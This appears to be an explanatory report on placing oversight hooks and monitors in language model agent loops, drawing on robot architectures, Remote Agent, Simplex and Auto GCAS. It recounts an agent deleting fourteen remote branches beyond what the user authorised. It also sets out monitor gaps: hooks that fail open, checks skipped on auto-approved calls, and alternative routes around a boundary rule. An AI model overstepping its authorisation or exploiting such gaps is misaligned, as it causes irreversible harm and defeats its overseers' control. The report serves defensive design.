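# Where oversight hooks belong in the control loop of language model agents

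## What are an agent's control loop and an oversight hook?

A language model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and a set of tools, then lets the model choose, step by step, which tool to use next. Coding agents, a familiar example, read files, run commands and edit programs on a developer's machine. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, builds the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and feeds back the results. The agent's control loop is this repeated cycle of taking in information, deciding, acting and observing the result.

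An oversight hook is a fixed point in the control loop where something outside the model can observe, change, block or stop what happens next. The monitor that makes the judgment at a hook may be a few lines of code, a second model or a person. Robot engineers faced the question of where to put hooks decades ago, and so did the designers of belief-desire-intention agents, programs that keep explicit records of their beliefs, their goals and the plans they have committed to. The basic difficulty is timing, because a monitor placed early in the loop has little information about what the agent will do, and one placed late may run after the agent has already acted.

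### One run, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository. Local branches are stored on the developer's own machine, and remote ones on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them and issued a delete command. Anthropic objects that the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised.

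Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the machinery for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to replay such a run. (The branch counts that follow are invented.)

1. The harness assembles the input. In Codex this is a list of items: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on file permissions and on when to ask the user, the current directory, and finally the user's message about old branches.
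2. The model reads the list and generates a response. The response can contain some reasoning, followed by a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Here it asks for the shell tool, with a command that lists remote branches.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the output, say forty branch names, to the input.
4. The harness queries the model again with the longer list. The model reasons about which names look old and proposes a second tool call, a command that deletes fourteen of them.
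5. The harness runs that too. The server drops the fourteen branches, and its reply goes onto the list.
6. On the third query the model makes no tool call. It writes a message to the user reporting that it has removed fourteen old branches, and the loop ends.

Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final answer, while Anthropic's guide to building on Claude Code counts each iteration of the loop as a turn. To avoid confusion, this report uses "pass" for one model call and the tool calls it produces. The run above took three passes. Its trajectory is the complete record of its inputs, reasoning, actions and results.

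### Four stages, and the data at each

We can divide the loop into four stages: perception, planning, action and self-evaluation. The first three come from the sense-plan-act scheme of early robotics. A monitor can only check data that exists at its hook, so the stages matter mainly for the data they produce.

| Stage | What happens | Data available to a monitor | In the branch run |
|---|---|---|---|
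| Perception | The harness assembles the input | User messages, instructions, files, earlier tool results | The request; the forty names |
| Planning | The model works out what to do | Written reasoning or a summary of it, sometimes an explicit plan | Which names count as old, and whether remote branches are in scope |
| Action | The model proposes a tool call and the harness runs it | Tool name and arguments; afterwards, the output | The delete command; the server's reply |
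| Self-evaluation | The model judges its progress and continues or stops | The next tool call, or a final message | The report of fourteen removals |

The table separates planning, judging progress and proposing the next action, but a language model agent does all three in one model call. In a classical robot, these stages could be separate programs, and an engineer could intercept the data passed between them. In step 4, a single model response contained both the decision that remote branches could be deleted and the command to delete them. The harness can't approve such a decision before the command is written. It can only read both together and then block the command.

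Self-evaluation leaves the least evidence in the record. The harness treats a response without a tool call as the sign that the agent believes the job is complete, because it has no dedicated field for that belief. If the model's judgement is wrong, the record contains little more than a confident closing message.

The harness may not have all of the planning data. In Bolin's example, the reasoning arrives at the user's machine as a short summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. A hook in the local harness works from the summary, so a monitor that needs the full reasoning has to run on the provider's servers. A hook's position therefore includes both when it fires and whose computer it runs on.

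### Observe, modify, veto, interrupt

At any of these points a hook can do one or more of four things.

An observing hook records what passes through it without changing it. A hook that logs every shell command would have preserved the fourteen branch names, which would help whoever has to restore the branches.

A hook can modify the data and let the loop continue. For example, it could add git's dry-run flag to the delete command, so that git would list what it was about to remove without removing anything. Hooks can also modify inputs. Anthropic runs a detector over tool results to look for prompt injection, which is text planted in the material an agent reads in order to redirect the agent. When the detector flags a result, it attaches a warning and passes the result along without blocking it.

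A veto refuses one proposed action while the agent keeps running. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) replaces the human approver. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to bypass the block. The agent in the branch run might then ask which branches the user meant.

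To interrupt is to halt or redirect the agent in the middle of its task. As a backstop, auto mode stops the model after three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, and turns to the human, or ends the process if no human is there. A cruder form of interruption needs no judgement. Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer cap the number of passes or the money spent. A cap of one pass would have stopped the branch run after the listing, but it would also have stopped every harmless run that needed a second pass.

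All of this except observation requires the agent to wait. A synchronous check pauses the loop until the monitor answers, while an asynchronous one lets the agent continue as the monitor works. Anthropic's reference for Claude Code makes hooks synchronous by default and allows some to run in the background, but warns that a background hook cannot block an action because the action will already have finished. Google's *Tailor Gemini CLI to your workflow with hooks* describes the same default for its command-line agent, which waits for each hook to complete before continuing. Waiting delays every pass through the loop, and a slow monitor, such as a second model that reasons at length or a person who is away, can take more time than the agent's own work. Later review doesn't delay the agent and can be as thorough as anyone likes, but it cannot prevent the actions it examines.

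### Hook points in current products

Developers do not have to build these points themselves. The table lists the main hook or hooks at each point in Claude Code, Docker Agent, and Dapr Agents, an open-source framework. Docker's *Hooks* documents Docker Agent, and Dapr's *Hooks and Human-in-the-Loop* covers Dapr Agents.

| Point in the loop | Claude Code | Docker Agent | Dapr Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
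| Before a model call | `UserPromptSubmit`, `PostToolBatch`: can block | `before_llm_call`: can block or rewrite the input | `before_llm_call`: can rewrite, skip or deny |
| After a model call | `MessageDisplay`: changes only what the screen shows | `after_llm_call`: observes | `after_llm_call`: can rewrite the response |
| Before a tool call | `PreToolUse`: can allow, deny, ask the user, postpone or rewrite | `tool_guard`: can deny or ask the user | `before_tool_call`: can rewrite, skip, deny or wait for a person |
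| At a permission request | `PermissionRequest`: can answer for the user | `permission_request`: can answer for the user | No separate point |
| After a tool call | `PostToolUse`: can replace the result the model reads | `tool_response_transform`: can replace the result | Reserved, not yet active |
| At stop | `Stop`: can send the agent back to work | `stop`: observes | None |

Other vendors place hooks at similar points. OpenAI's Codex has them before and after tool use, at permission requests and when the agent stops. Oracle's *Hooks* describes hooks for Locus agents before and after the whole run, each model call and each tool call. The similarity is unsurprising because data passes between the model, the harness and the outside world at these points. Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* also includes a less common hook that runs before the model selects a tool and can filter the list of available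 tools. For example, removing every tool that reaches the server prevents an agent from deleting a remote branch, however it interprets the request.

The row for hooks before the tool call is the only one where all three systems can both refuse an action and bring in a human. After a model call, Dapr ignores a denial because the model has already produced its output.

A hook that runs after a tool call can hide the result from the model, trim it or annotate it. Docker lists its general post-tool event as able to block, but at that point it can block only the next step. Anthropic states that replacing a tool's output changes only what the model sees, and that any files written, commands executed or network requests sent have already taken effect. In the branch run, a `PostToolUse` hook would fire after the agent had deleted fourteen branches from the server. It could raise an alarm or stop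 the agent from deleting more. To restore the branches, someone who still had the commits would have to push them back as a new action.

Claude Code's stop hook also has a misleading name, since its main function is to keep the agent working. It runs when the agent has finished responding and can block it from stopping, in which case the hook's reason becomes the agent's next instruction. The hook can do this up to eight times in a row before the harness overrides it. This is useful for making the agent continue when tests fail, but the hook can't halt an agent that is still working.

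Hooks with similar names can also cover different calls. Claude Code runs `PreToolUse` before practically every tool call, whether or not the call needs permission. Docker's `pre_tool_use` helps with approvals by default and does not run on calls that the harness approves automatically, so a safety check placed there is skipped when the agent has the most freedom. Docker provides `tool_guard` for checks that must always run. If a monitor crashes or times out, Claude Code generally lets the action proceed (failing open) unless the developer has chosen otherwise, while Docker's guard blocks it (failing closed). Failing open is an odd default for a hook meant to prevent irreversible harm.

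### Before, during and after

Researchers who want guarantees about agents divide the timeline into fewer stages. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, distinguishes three moments at which a system can verify what an agent does.

Pre-execution verification checks the whole plan before the agent takes any action. It is the only one of the three that can reject a harmful sequence before its first step, but it needs a complete plan to check. Runtime verification checks each action just before it runs, or a few steps ahead at most. It works when the agent plans as it goes, but it cannot assess actions the agent has not yet generated. Post-hoc verification examines the full record after the task is over. It is useful for auditing and later training, but it cannot prevent anything during the run. Despite its name, a `PreToolUse` hook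 belongs to runtime verification, because it fires before a tool call, when the agent is already running.

The branch run shows why the distinction matters. When the user typed the request, there was no plan to verify, and the agent could not have named the branches it would delete because it had not yet listed them. A pre-execution check would have had only the vague request to go on, while a runtime check would have had the actual command, including the branch names, before the branches were deleted.

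Dantas and colleagues assign 15 of the 38 studies to the pre-execution moment, 8 to runtime and 6 to post-hoc, and the other 9 have no defined moment. Most of the pre-execution studies require a finite workflow specified in advance, which suits a fixed business process. A general coding agent rarely has such a workflow because it picks each command after reading the result of the last, so the largest group of studies is also the hardest to apply to these agents.

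### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor at any hook can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. The monitor blocks 15 of the dangerous calls and lets 5 through. Its false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. It also blocks 49 of the harmless calls. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, here 49 out of 980, or 5%.

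The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The monitor's false positive rate was only 5%, yet 49 of the 64 calls it blocked, about three in four, were harmless. When danger is rare, even a fairly good monitor raises mostly false alarms, and a person who reviews them will soon notice. Making the monitor stricter usually lowers the miss rate but raises the false positive rate. Anthropic ran into this trade-off with the two stages of its own classifier.

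The acceptable false positive rate for a hook depends on what the hook does when it fires. If errors are independent, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate will flag at least one call in about 64% of harmless 20-call runs. If the monitor only vetoes the flagged call, the agent has to retry, and the run usually recovers. If it ends the run instead, nearly two-thirds of these harmless runs will stop before they finish.

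## What did layered robot architectures teach about detecting failure?

A monitor's error rates matter only if the monitor runs when a failure is detectable. Early mobile robots gave monitors few chances to detect failures because the robots did most of their sensing before they moved. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* describes sense-plan-act, the design that dominated robotics until about 1985. A sensing system turned sonar or camera readings into a model of the world, a planner used the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan. Information flowed only in that direction. Researchers worked almost entirely on modelling and planning, since executing a finished plan seemed as easy as running a computer program.

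Robots that planned first and then acted failed in two ways when their surroundings changed. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. And when a step had an unexpected outcome, the robot went on to the next step anyway. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", in which somebody has to chase a robot that has taken a wrong turn and press its emergency stop. Both problems come from stored information that no longer matches reality. The world model describes an earlier state of the world, the plan describes an intended one, and the robot tracks its place in the plan by assuming that every earlier step succeeded.

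A language model agent can detect failure more easily than these robots could, because the harness returns the result of each tool call before the model chooses the next. It loses this advantage if someone approves a whole plan and the harness runs it without further checks. In the branch-deletion run, for instance, a colleague could push new work to one of the fourteen branches between the approval and the deletion.

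### Subsumption, and which layer has the last word

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) introduces the subsumption architecture, which divides the control system into layers that each run all the way from sensing to action. Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, layer 1 makes it wander, and layer 2 sends it towards distant places that look reachable. The engineer builds and debugs layer 0, never alters it again, and adds the next layer on top.

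The layers consist of small modules that pass messages along wires, and a higher layer controls a lower one by interfering with those messages. It can suppress a message on its way into a module, replacing it with another for a set time, or inhibit a module's output, so that the message is lost. The lower layer keeps running throughout. If the higher layer is too slow to produce anything, the lower layer's commands go through as before, and the robot still avoids walls. Brooks's robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for some hours without a collision, although Brooks concedes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

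In a subsumption architecture, higher layers can override lower ones, so a safety check in the bottom layer may not take effect, even if that layer is simple, well tested and always on. Layer 0 of Brooks's robot has two protective modules: Runaway steers away from nearby objects, and Collide sends a halt signal when something is directly ahead. Once layer 1 is running, its Avoid module suppresses Runaway's commands and substitutes its own heading. Brooks describes no wire that suppresses the halt signal, but the architecture allows one, so the halt is protected only until someone adds it.

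Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone experimented with subsumption and found, in a critique Gat quotes, that the low level should sometimes override the high one. They also found that the upper layers depended on the inner workings of the lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behaviour could force a redesign of the whole controller. A safety layer should keep working when everything above it is replaced, so it needs to make the final decision on each action and have inputs that the upper layers can't overwrite. Docker Agent's `pre_tool_use` hook has the same weakness as Runaway, because automatic approval bypasses it.

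### Controller, executive and planner

Subsumption also seemed to reach a limit on what it could do. Its most ambitious robot, Herbert, was built to fetch soda cans, and Gat knows of no record of it completing the task flawlessly. Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, had higher layers that gave the lower ones advice instead of overriding them. They ran dozens of trials of an easier task without failing, but giving them a new task required rewriting their program.

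Around 1990, at least three groups came up with the same solution more or less independently. They kept a fast controller at the bottom and a slow planner at the top, and added an executive layer, or sequencer, between them to turn plans into running behaviours. James Firby's 1989 thesis has the earliest description. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, by Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, presents a version called 3T, after its three tiers.

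Gat separates the layers by how long their computations take and by what their stored information refers to. The last column of the table gives examples from Alfred, a small cylindrical robot that had twelve sonars and competed in a 1993 contest.

| Layer | Time it may take | Stored information | On Alfred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | A short, fixed limit on every cycle | None, or only what soon expires | Slows for obstacles, backs away from collisions |
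| Executive | Little, compared with how fast the surroundings change; no search | Memory of the past | Tries each possible exit in turn, with a time limit for each |
| Planner | Long enough for the robot to change behaviour several times | Predictions about the future | Plans paths through a maze |

Fast and slow here are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. Gat points out that a planner could do the controller's job if the world changed slowly enough.

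Alfred's collision routine shows how timing can decide where a check goes. The robot detected collisions from the current its motors drew, and by the time it could detect one, mechanical stress had already built up in the drive. Stopping would have held the stress in place, so the robot had to back up quickly. Gat would ideally have put this response in the executive, but it went into the controller because the executive would have been slower.

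The same routine slowed the robot after a single sign of an obstacle but let it speed up again only after a succession of clear readings. A sonar pulse can glance off a smooth wall and never return, so one clear reading was weak evidence that the way was clear. This rule caused some needless slowing (false positives) but reduced the number of missed walls (false negatives), and Gat reports that the robot reliably slowed down in cluttered areas.

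### Components that detect their own failures

Gat's main rule about failure is that controller algorithms should "fail cognizantly". Nobody can build a behaviour that never fails on a real robot, but an engineer can aim for one that always detects when it has failed, so that the executive or the planner can respond. The robot Alfred's wall-following routine applied this idea to its sonar. It rejected readings that put the wall implausibly far away and steered by the heading it had at the last good reading. If it travelled more than two metres without another good reading, it stopped.

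The rule is limited because a component can detect when it fails at the task it was designed for, but not when that task is the wrong thing to do. A wall-follower that smoothly follows the wrong wall detects no failure. In the branch run, the delete command also succeeded, and the server confirmed it. To catch the mistake, a monitor would have to compare the command with what the user wanted, which the shell tool has no access to.

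The executive in 3T has more to compare. It works from a library of short procedures called reactive action packages, and each one states the condition that counts as success. Bonasso and colleagues give the example of a robot that attaches itself to the hull of a spaceship:

1. The executive picks a method to suit the situation: magnets if the hull contains iron, a gripper if it doesn't.
2. It switches on the skills, the low-level behaviours that approach the site and make the attachment.
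3. It also waits for an event monitor, a small program that reads the output of other skills, to report that the robot has docked.
4. When the report arrives, the success condition becomes true and the procedure ends. In the full architecture, the planner can then mark its task as complete and start the next.

The executive waits for evidence about the state of the world instead of inferring success from having issued the right commands. A timeout can also end the wait if no report comes. Agent harnesses by default end the run when the model stops calling tools, without waiting for such evidence.

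Bonasso and colleagues tested recovery in a robot that searched for people by the colour of their shirts by showing it the colour and then hiding it. The robot stopped, investigated, and went back to searching when it found nothing. This evidence is informal, with no count of failures, but it shows the executive detecting that a condition it relied on no longer held.

### Checking requests on their way down

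A success condition can reveal a bad action only after the action has started. Researchers at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, added a check before actions start. *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots* (Py and Ingrand, 2004) describes their approach, which places a real-time controller called R2C, the request and report checker, inside the robot's software architecture.

The LAAS robots have a functional level at the bottom, made of modules that each contain a control loop or a piece of data processing. A module accepts requests for its services and reports back when a service finishes or is interrupted. The decision level at the top plans and supervises. R2C sits between the two and checks requests from the decision level, requests between modules, and the use of resources. Because it runs in step with the modules, it can check a new request against what the other modules are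 doing.

Suppose the decision level sends a request to drive while the robot's arm is extended. The drive module has no information about the arm, and the planner's information may be out of date. R2C has the current state of both the drive module and the arm, so a rule against that combination can stop the request.

Checking at this boundary lets engineers write rules about a planner's requests without understanding the search that produced them. Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, also at LAAS, single out advanced decision-making software as a particular concern for the dependability of autonomous systems. A planner that searches can produce sequences that nobody has tested, and proving all of them safe is hard, but it has to express the result as requests in a known format, which rules can cover. Checks inside each lower-level module would miss conflicts between modules. Py and Ingrand also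 point to growing complexity as a reason for the extra control. *Hippo and GenoM* (Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues, 2021) continues this work, using a formal model of the robot's software both to verify it and to run it.

R2C can enforce only rules that its engineers can write in terms of requests, reports and resources. It cannot check whether the goal was sensible, and it does not take over the driving as a fallback controller would. The tool-call boundary in a language model agent resembles the one at LAAS, since every call has a name and arguments. But one shell command can contain an entire program, so it is harder to write rules for than the robot's requests, which used a small vocabulary.

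### The Remote Agent deadlock

In May 1999 NASA handed control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 to Remote Agent, a system with much the same layers. It combined a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program called Livingstone, and sent its commands to the spacecraft's ordinary flight software. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes two loops for handling faults.

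The quick loop worked on single commands. When the executive switched on the camera, for example, Livingstone observed the command and predicted what the sensors should read. If the actual readings differed, it worked out the most likely fault and suggested a repair, and the plan stayed in force while the executive tried it. If every repair failed, the slow loop took over. The executive discarded the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and asked the planner for a new plan. The standby was essential because planning took 50 to 90 minutes. NASA JPL's news release *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* adds that if a problem is too serious for either loop, the software stops trying to fix it and waits for help from Earth.

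Both loops worked when tested with a simulated fault. Rayman (1999) recounts in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the operations team made the camera appear to be stuck on. Remote Agent tried several times to switch it off, then produced a second plan that allowed for the camera's extra power use and began to carry it out.

The real failure came the next morning. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) dates it to about 7 am Pacific time on Tuesday 18 May, when it became apparent that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting as planned. Plan execution had stopped, but the spacecraft was healthy and, according to its telemetry, the rest of Remote Agent was too.

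The cause was a deadlock between two threads, parts of the executive that run at the same time. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reconstruct it:

1. One thread compares a counter of incoming events with the value it last recorded. The numbers match, so there is nothing new to handle, and the thread is about to go to sleep until the next event.
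2. In the gap before it sleeps, an event arrives and the counter goes up.
3. The thread sleeps anyway, because it has already made the comparison. It has missed the event that should have kept it awake.
4. The other thread can't send another event until the sleeping thread sends it one. Each now waits for the other indefinitely.

The programmers had left out a critical section, a marker that stops anything from happening between the comparison and the sleep. That gap was tiny, and more than 300 hours of system-level testing on a ground testbed had never exposed the error.

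Remote Agent did not report the problem because the executive, the component that checked whether the plan was succeeding, had itself stopped. Livingstone based its predictions on the commands the executive sent. Without a shutdown command, it would have predicted that the engine was still running, which matched the engine's actual state. The components also sent regular "I'm still alive" messages to the ground, but these showed only that a program was running, not that the plan was moving forward.

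People on the ground detected the failure that the on-board monitors could not. They had a file of predicted commands, and the telemetry included a record of Remote Agent's internal events. Bernard and colleagues say this record let the team rule out an aborted plan or a single lost command almost immediately. The team queried the executive before changing anything, to avoid destroying evidence, and stopped the experiment that afternoon.

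Two safeguards did not depend on a working executive. The RAX Manager, a separate program in a different programming language, carried all communication between Remote Agent and the flight software and could shut Remote Agent down. The other was a back-up command that Remote Agent had issued when it switched the engine on, before anything had gone wrong. Rayman reports that this command finally turned the engine off. The manager gave the controllers a reliable way to stop the agent, but it didn't detect the missing command, because independent software helps only with the failures it checks for.

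The same programming mistake had already turned up in the executive's own monitoring process. Two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues analysed part of the executive with a model checker, a program that explores every order in which concurrent tasks can run. One of the five errors they found was a missing critical section in the process that compared the conditions tasks depended on with the recorded state of the spacecraft. This process slept when nothing had changed, and without the critical section it could miss a fault that appeared just before it went to sleep. The 1999 deadlock was in the code that ran the plan, which was written after that analysis. A monitor written in the same language, by the same team, on the same system of threads is likely to share such mistakes with the code it watches, and may fail in the same circumstances.

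A second run on the Friday completed the experiment's objectives. The project had judged a repeat of the deadlock unlikely and chose not to upload a fix that nobody had tested thoroughly. A different failure occurred in this run when a message about the ion engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, leaving it with an incorrect record of the engine. The error was harmless, but Bernard and colleagues note that periodic updates would have avoided it. Remote Agent received most monitor values only when they changed, so it could not distinguish a lost message from no change.

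### The lessons as tests

Two incidents on one spacecraft aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, and most of the other robot evidence is engineers' accounts of what worked. The lessons are more useful as hypotheses to test on a particular system.

Checks should run at the time scale of the hazard, because a monitor prevents harm only if the system can detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the action before the harm becomes irreversible. Designers can test this by injecting the fault and timing the response. A planner that needs 50 minutes is too slow for nearly every physical hazard, which is why the robots kept their collision checks in the controller. Unlike a moving robot, a harness can make a call wait for a synchronous check, but this works only when the harm would come from that call, since a job the agent has already started in the background will keep running.

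Checks belong at narrow interfaces. A check at a boundary can enforce a rule only if every relevant command crosses that boundary and contains the information the rule needs. Testers can look for gaps by trying to produce the forbidden effect by every available route. For a rule against deleting remote branches, they would try the plain git command, then a script that contains it, then a direct request to the server. If any attempt succeeds, the interface is wider than its designer thought.

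Failures should be reported upward, so when a component fails or goes silent, something outside it should raise an alarm within a fixed time. Testers can check this by freezing each component in turn, including the monitors, and dropping messages between them. Remote Agent would have failed this test with its executive frozen, because no on-board program raised an alarm when a real deadlock stopped the plan. Testers would not have needed to hit the rare timing that caused the deadlock, because they could have stopped the thread themselves.

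## How did engineers veto the actions of controllers they could not verify?

The request checker at LAAS could refuse a command but had no alternative command to send. A refusal is enough when the robot is standing still, but a robot already rolling towards a wall has to brake. Control engineers therefore paired the veto with a second controller that takes over.

Engineers needed a veto because some components cannot be verified. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives two examples. After major surgery, a patient may press a button to get more morphine from a pump, but the patient's behavior cannot be verified. In an airliner, the guidance software is too complex to certify to the highest safety level, yet it steers an autopilot that is certified to that level. In both cases, the whole system must be safe whatever the unverified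 part does.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha published a general solution, called the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

Sha explains the idea with a sorting problem. Some engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, and they also have a fast one that they can't prove correct. They can still use the fast one:

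1. They run the two programs in separate virtual machines, so that a fault in the fast program cannot corrupt the slow one.
2. They let the fast program touch the list only through a small verified component, which allows it to reorder items but not to add, delete or change them.
3. They set a timer based on the fast program's promised speed.
4. If the fast program finishes in time, the verified component checks that the list is in order and releases it. Otherwise the slow program does the sorting.

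The result is correct however badly the fast program behaves, and the worst outcome is a delay. But the method works only because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one, and because a wrong answer does no harm before the check.

A moving machine offers neither. Engineers often can't determine whether a steering command is correct, and the machine keeps moving while they try. Sha's rule for this case is weaker: reject a command if it might lead to a state that the simple controller can't stabilise, and give it the benefit of the doubt otherwise. In each control cycle, a Simplex system does the following:

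1. The untrusted controller, which might be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A switch predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, the switch sends the fallback's command to the motors instead.

The switch can also return control to the unverified controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which considers the design for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the switch does this once the system is safe and stable. If it returns control too soon, the two controllers can alternate rapidly near the danger line and wear out the machinery. Some designs therefore keep the fallback in control until the machine meets a separate release condition or a person resets it.

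Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the guarantee holds only if the switch and the fallback both execute correctly in every control cycle, and that an operating system fault that crashes either one removes it. Remote Agent's executive would have been a poor place for a Simplex switch because the switch could have stalled with it.

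### The recoverable set

Step 3 depends on what "could still keep the machine safe" means. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) first defines admissible states as those that currently break no safety rule. The recoverable set is a subset of these states. From any state in the recoverable set, the fallback controller can keep the machine within that set from then on.

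*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between an admissible state and a safe one with a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't safe because braking can no longer prevent a crash. A monitor that checks only whether a rule has been broken won't flag the car until it hits the wall.

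The machine starts in the recoverable set. In each cycle, it either carries out a command that the switch has found will keep it in the set or follows the fallback, which by definition keeps it there. The machine therefore never leaves the set. This safety argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof.

The argument depends on how well the fallback works and how accurate the prediction is. A car with worse brakes has a smaller recoverable set, and a car on ice has a smaller one than the engineer calculated for a dry road. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of testing whether a state belongs to the set. Engineers can compute a safe region in advance. This makes the check quick, but the computation becomes intractable for complicated machines, and the region tends to leave out many safe states. Alternatively,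 the system can simulate the fallback from the predicted state each time and check whether it reaches a known safe condition, such as standing still. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

Simulation also removes the need to verify the fallback itself, because a monitor can check each recovery path the fallback proposes. If the fallback fails to find a new safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed the check.

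Both methods still require engineering work. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which puts Simplex around deep-learning components, says that engineers must design the switching rule for each use case. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that the switching logic is limited by how well engineers can describe the states from which the fallback can recover.

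### How a slow monitor forces an early veto

A robot driving at a wall is simple enough to calculate by hand. Let *v* be its speed, *a* the rate at which it brakes, and *t* the total delay between sensing the wall and the brakes taking hold, including the time the monitor needs. During the delay the robot covers *vt*. Braking then takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The clear distance it needs is

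*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A robot moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds needs 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres to stop. The recoverable states are those with at least this much room, so the veto has to come before the robot has less than 1.6 metres left.

| Total delay | Distance covered during the delay | Braking distance | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 1.6 m |
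| 1 s | 2 m | 1.0 m | 3 m |
| 3 s | 6 m | 1.0 m | 7 m |
| 10 s | 20 m | 1.0 m | 21 m |

The braking distance stays the same, so the rest of the increase comes from the monitor's delay. With a ten-second delay, the switch has to trigger 21 metres from the wall, where the robot would nearly always have turned away by itself. A slow monitor therefore produces more false positives, even if its judgements are accurate. The alternative is to slow the robot down, but with 1.6 metres of room and a ten-second delay, it could drive at only about 0.16 m/s.

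The formula also underestimates the safe distance if an untrusted controller accelerates during the delay, because it assumes that the robot's speed stays constant. If the robot accelerates at 2 m/s² for the 0.3-second delay, it covers 0.69 metres, reaches 2.6 m/s and needs another 1.69 metres to stop. The safe distance rises from 1.6 to about 2.4 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the usual correction, which is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin based on the length of a time step and the fastest rate at which the state can change.

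### The F-16 that pulls itself up

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The unconscious pilot could not respond to the cockpit's "altitude, altitude" warning, its instruction to pull up, or the instructor's three shouts over the radio. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

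Auto GCAS is a Simplex system in which the untrusted controller is the pilot. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery manoeuvre began immediately. If that path, plus a buffer, touches the terrain on a digital map, the system takes over, and it returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. In the F-16, its only manoeuvre is to roll to wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. The designers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots trusted it partly because they had learned to do the same.

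Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would be useless in combat. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. They would then lose all of its protection, so a false positive could lead to later collisions that the system would have prevented.

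This is why Auto GCAS acts at the last moment. In 1995, researchers tested how late it could wait by having pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would have pulled up before that limit, so an intervention after it isn't a nuisance. The system can veto this late only because its check is fast and the recovery manoeuvre is predictable.

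Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, select a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or switch the system off. The system fails open, meaning that it does not activate if a subsystem it relies on has failed. The designers had good reason to choose this even for a hook in front of irreversible actions, because faulty navigation data could cause the aircraft to roll upside down and pull into the ground. Refusing a tool call rarely carries a danger of that kind, so the precedent gives little support for letting hooks in coding agents fail open.

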